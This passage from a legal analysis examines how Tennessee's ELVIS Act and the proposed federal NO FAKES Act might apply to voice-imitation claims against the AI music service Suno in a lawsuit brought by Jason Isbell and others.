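The plaintiffs argue that Suno knew the risk, because it asks users who record their own voices to consent to the processing of data that "may be considered biometric information". The consent form is good evidence that Suno had thought about biometric laws, but weaker evidence about training, because saving one user's voice for reuse is a different process from learning patterns across millions of recordings.

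### Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES Act

Tennessee, where Isbell lives, has the law that deals most directly with imitation by software. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, which took effect in July 2024, added voices to the state's protection for names, photographs and likenesses. It defines a voice to include a simulation that people can readily identify as a particular person's.

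The act also created two kinds of liability that matter for AI companies. One applies to anyone who makes a person's voice available to the public knowing that the person did not authorise it. The other applies to anyone who supplies a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's voice or likeness without permission.

The rule on tools plainly covers a website that offers a ready-made Jason Isbell voice, but it fits Suno badly because people use the service to make every kind of song and most of them presumably never ask for Isbell. Even the plaintiffs mention the rule's requirements of purpose and knowledge only "to the extent" that they rely on it. A working filter would strengthen Suno's position, since blocking Isbell's name is good evidence that producing his voice is not the product's main purpose. The plaintiffs might do better to target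 a voice that a user has saved from a song made with The Chicks' name, rather than the whole service. That saved voice has little function except to produce the same voice again, although the plaintiffs would still have to show that listeners can identify it as the band's.

The rule on making voices available applies whatever a product's main purpose, so it looks riskier for Suno. But it requires knowledge and a recognisable voice, which "Paper Bell" may not have. Suno could plausibly say it didn't know that a song made from a description resembled a particular singer, though this would be harder to claim if a musician had already reported the song.

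Tennessee law protects a person's identity for ten years after death, and after that for as long as someone keeps using it commercially. It therefore still covers Elvis Presley, who died in 1977 and whose estate is also suing Suno, but would not cover a forgotten singer who died the same year.

No federal statute gives everyone a right of this kind. In April 2025, a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill that would create one, the NO FAKES Act. That version would let people, and their heirs after death, control "digital replicas", meaning highly realistic computer-generated versions of their voices or appearance. It would also make companies liable for products designed primarily to produce unauthorised replicas of specific people, a test much like Tennessee's. Online services could avoid some liability by removing replicas after a complaint.

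The bill would help singers in states with weak publicity laws, but only against convincing imitations. It probably wouldn't cover most of the songs in the Isbell complaint, because they suggest a musician without sounding much like the real person. The bill was apparently still a proposal in late November 2026, since Houghton describes the amended complaint as still relying on state publicity laws.
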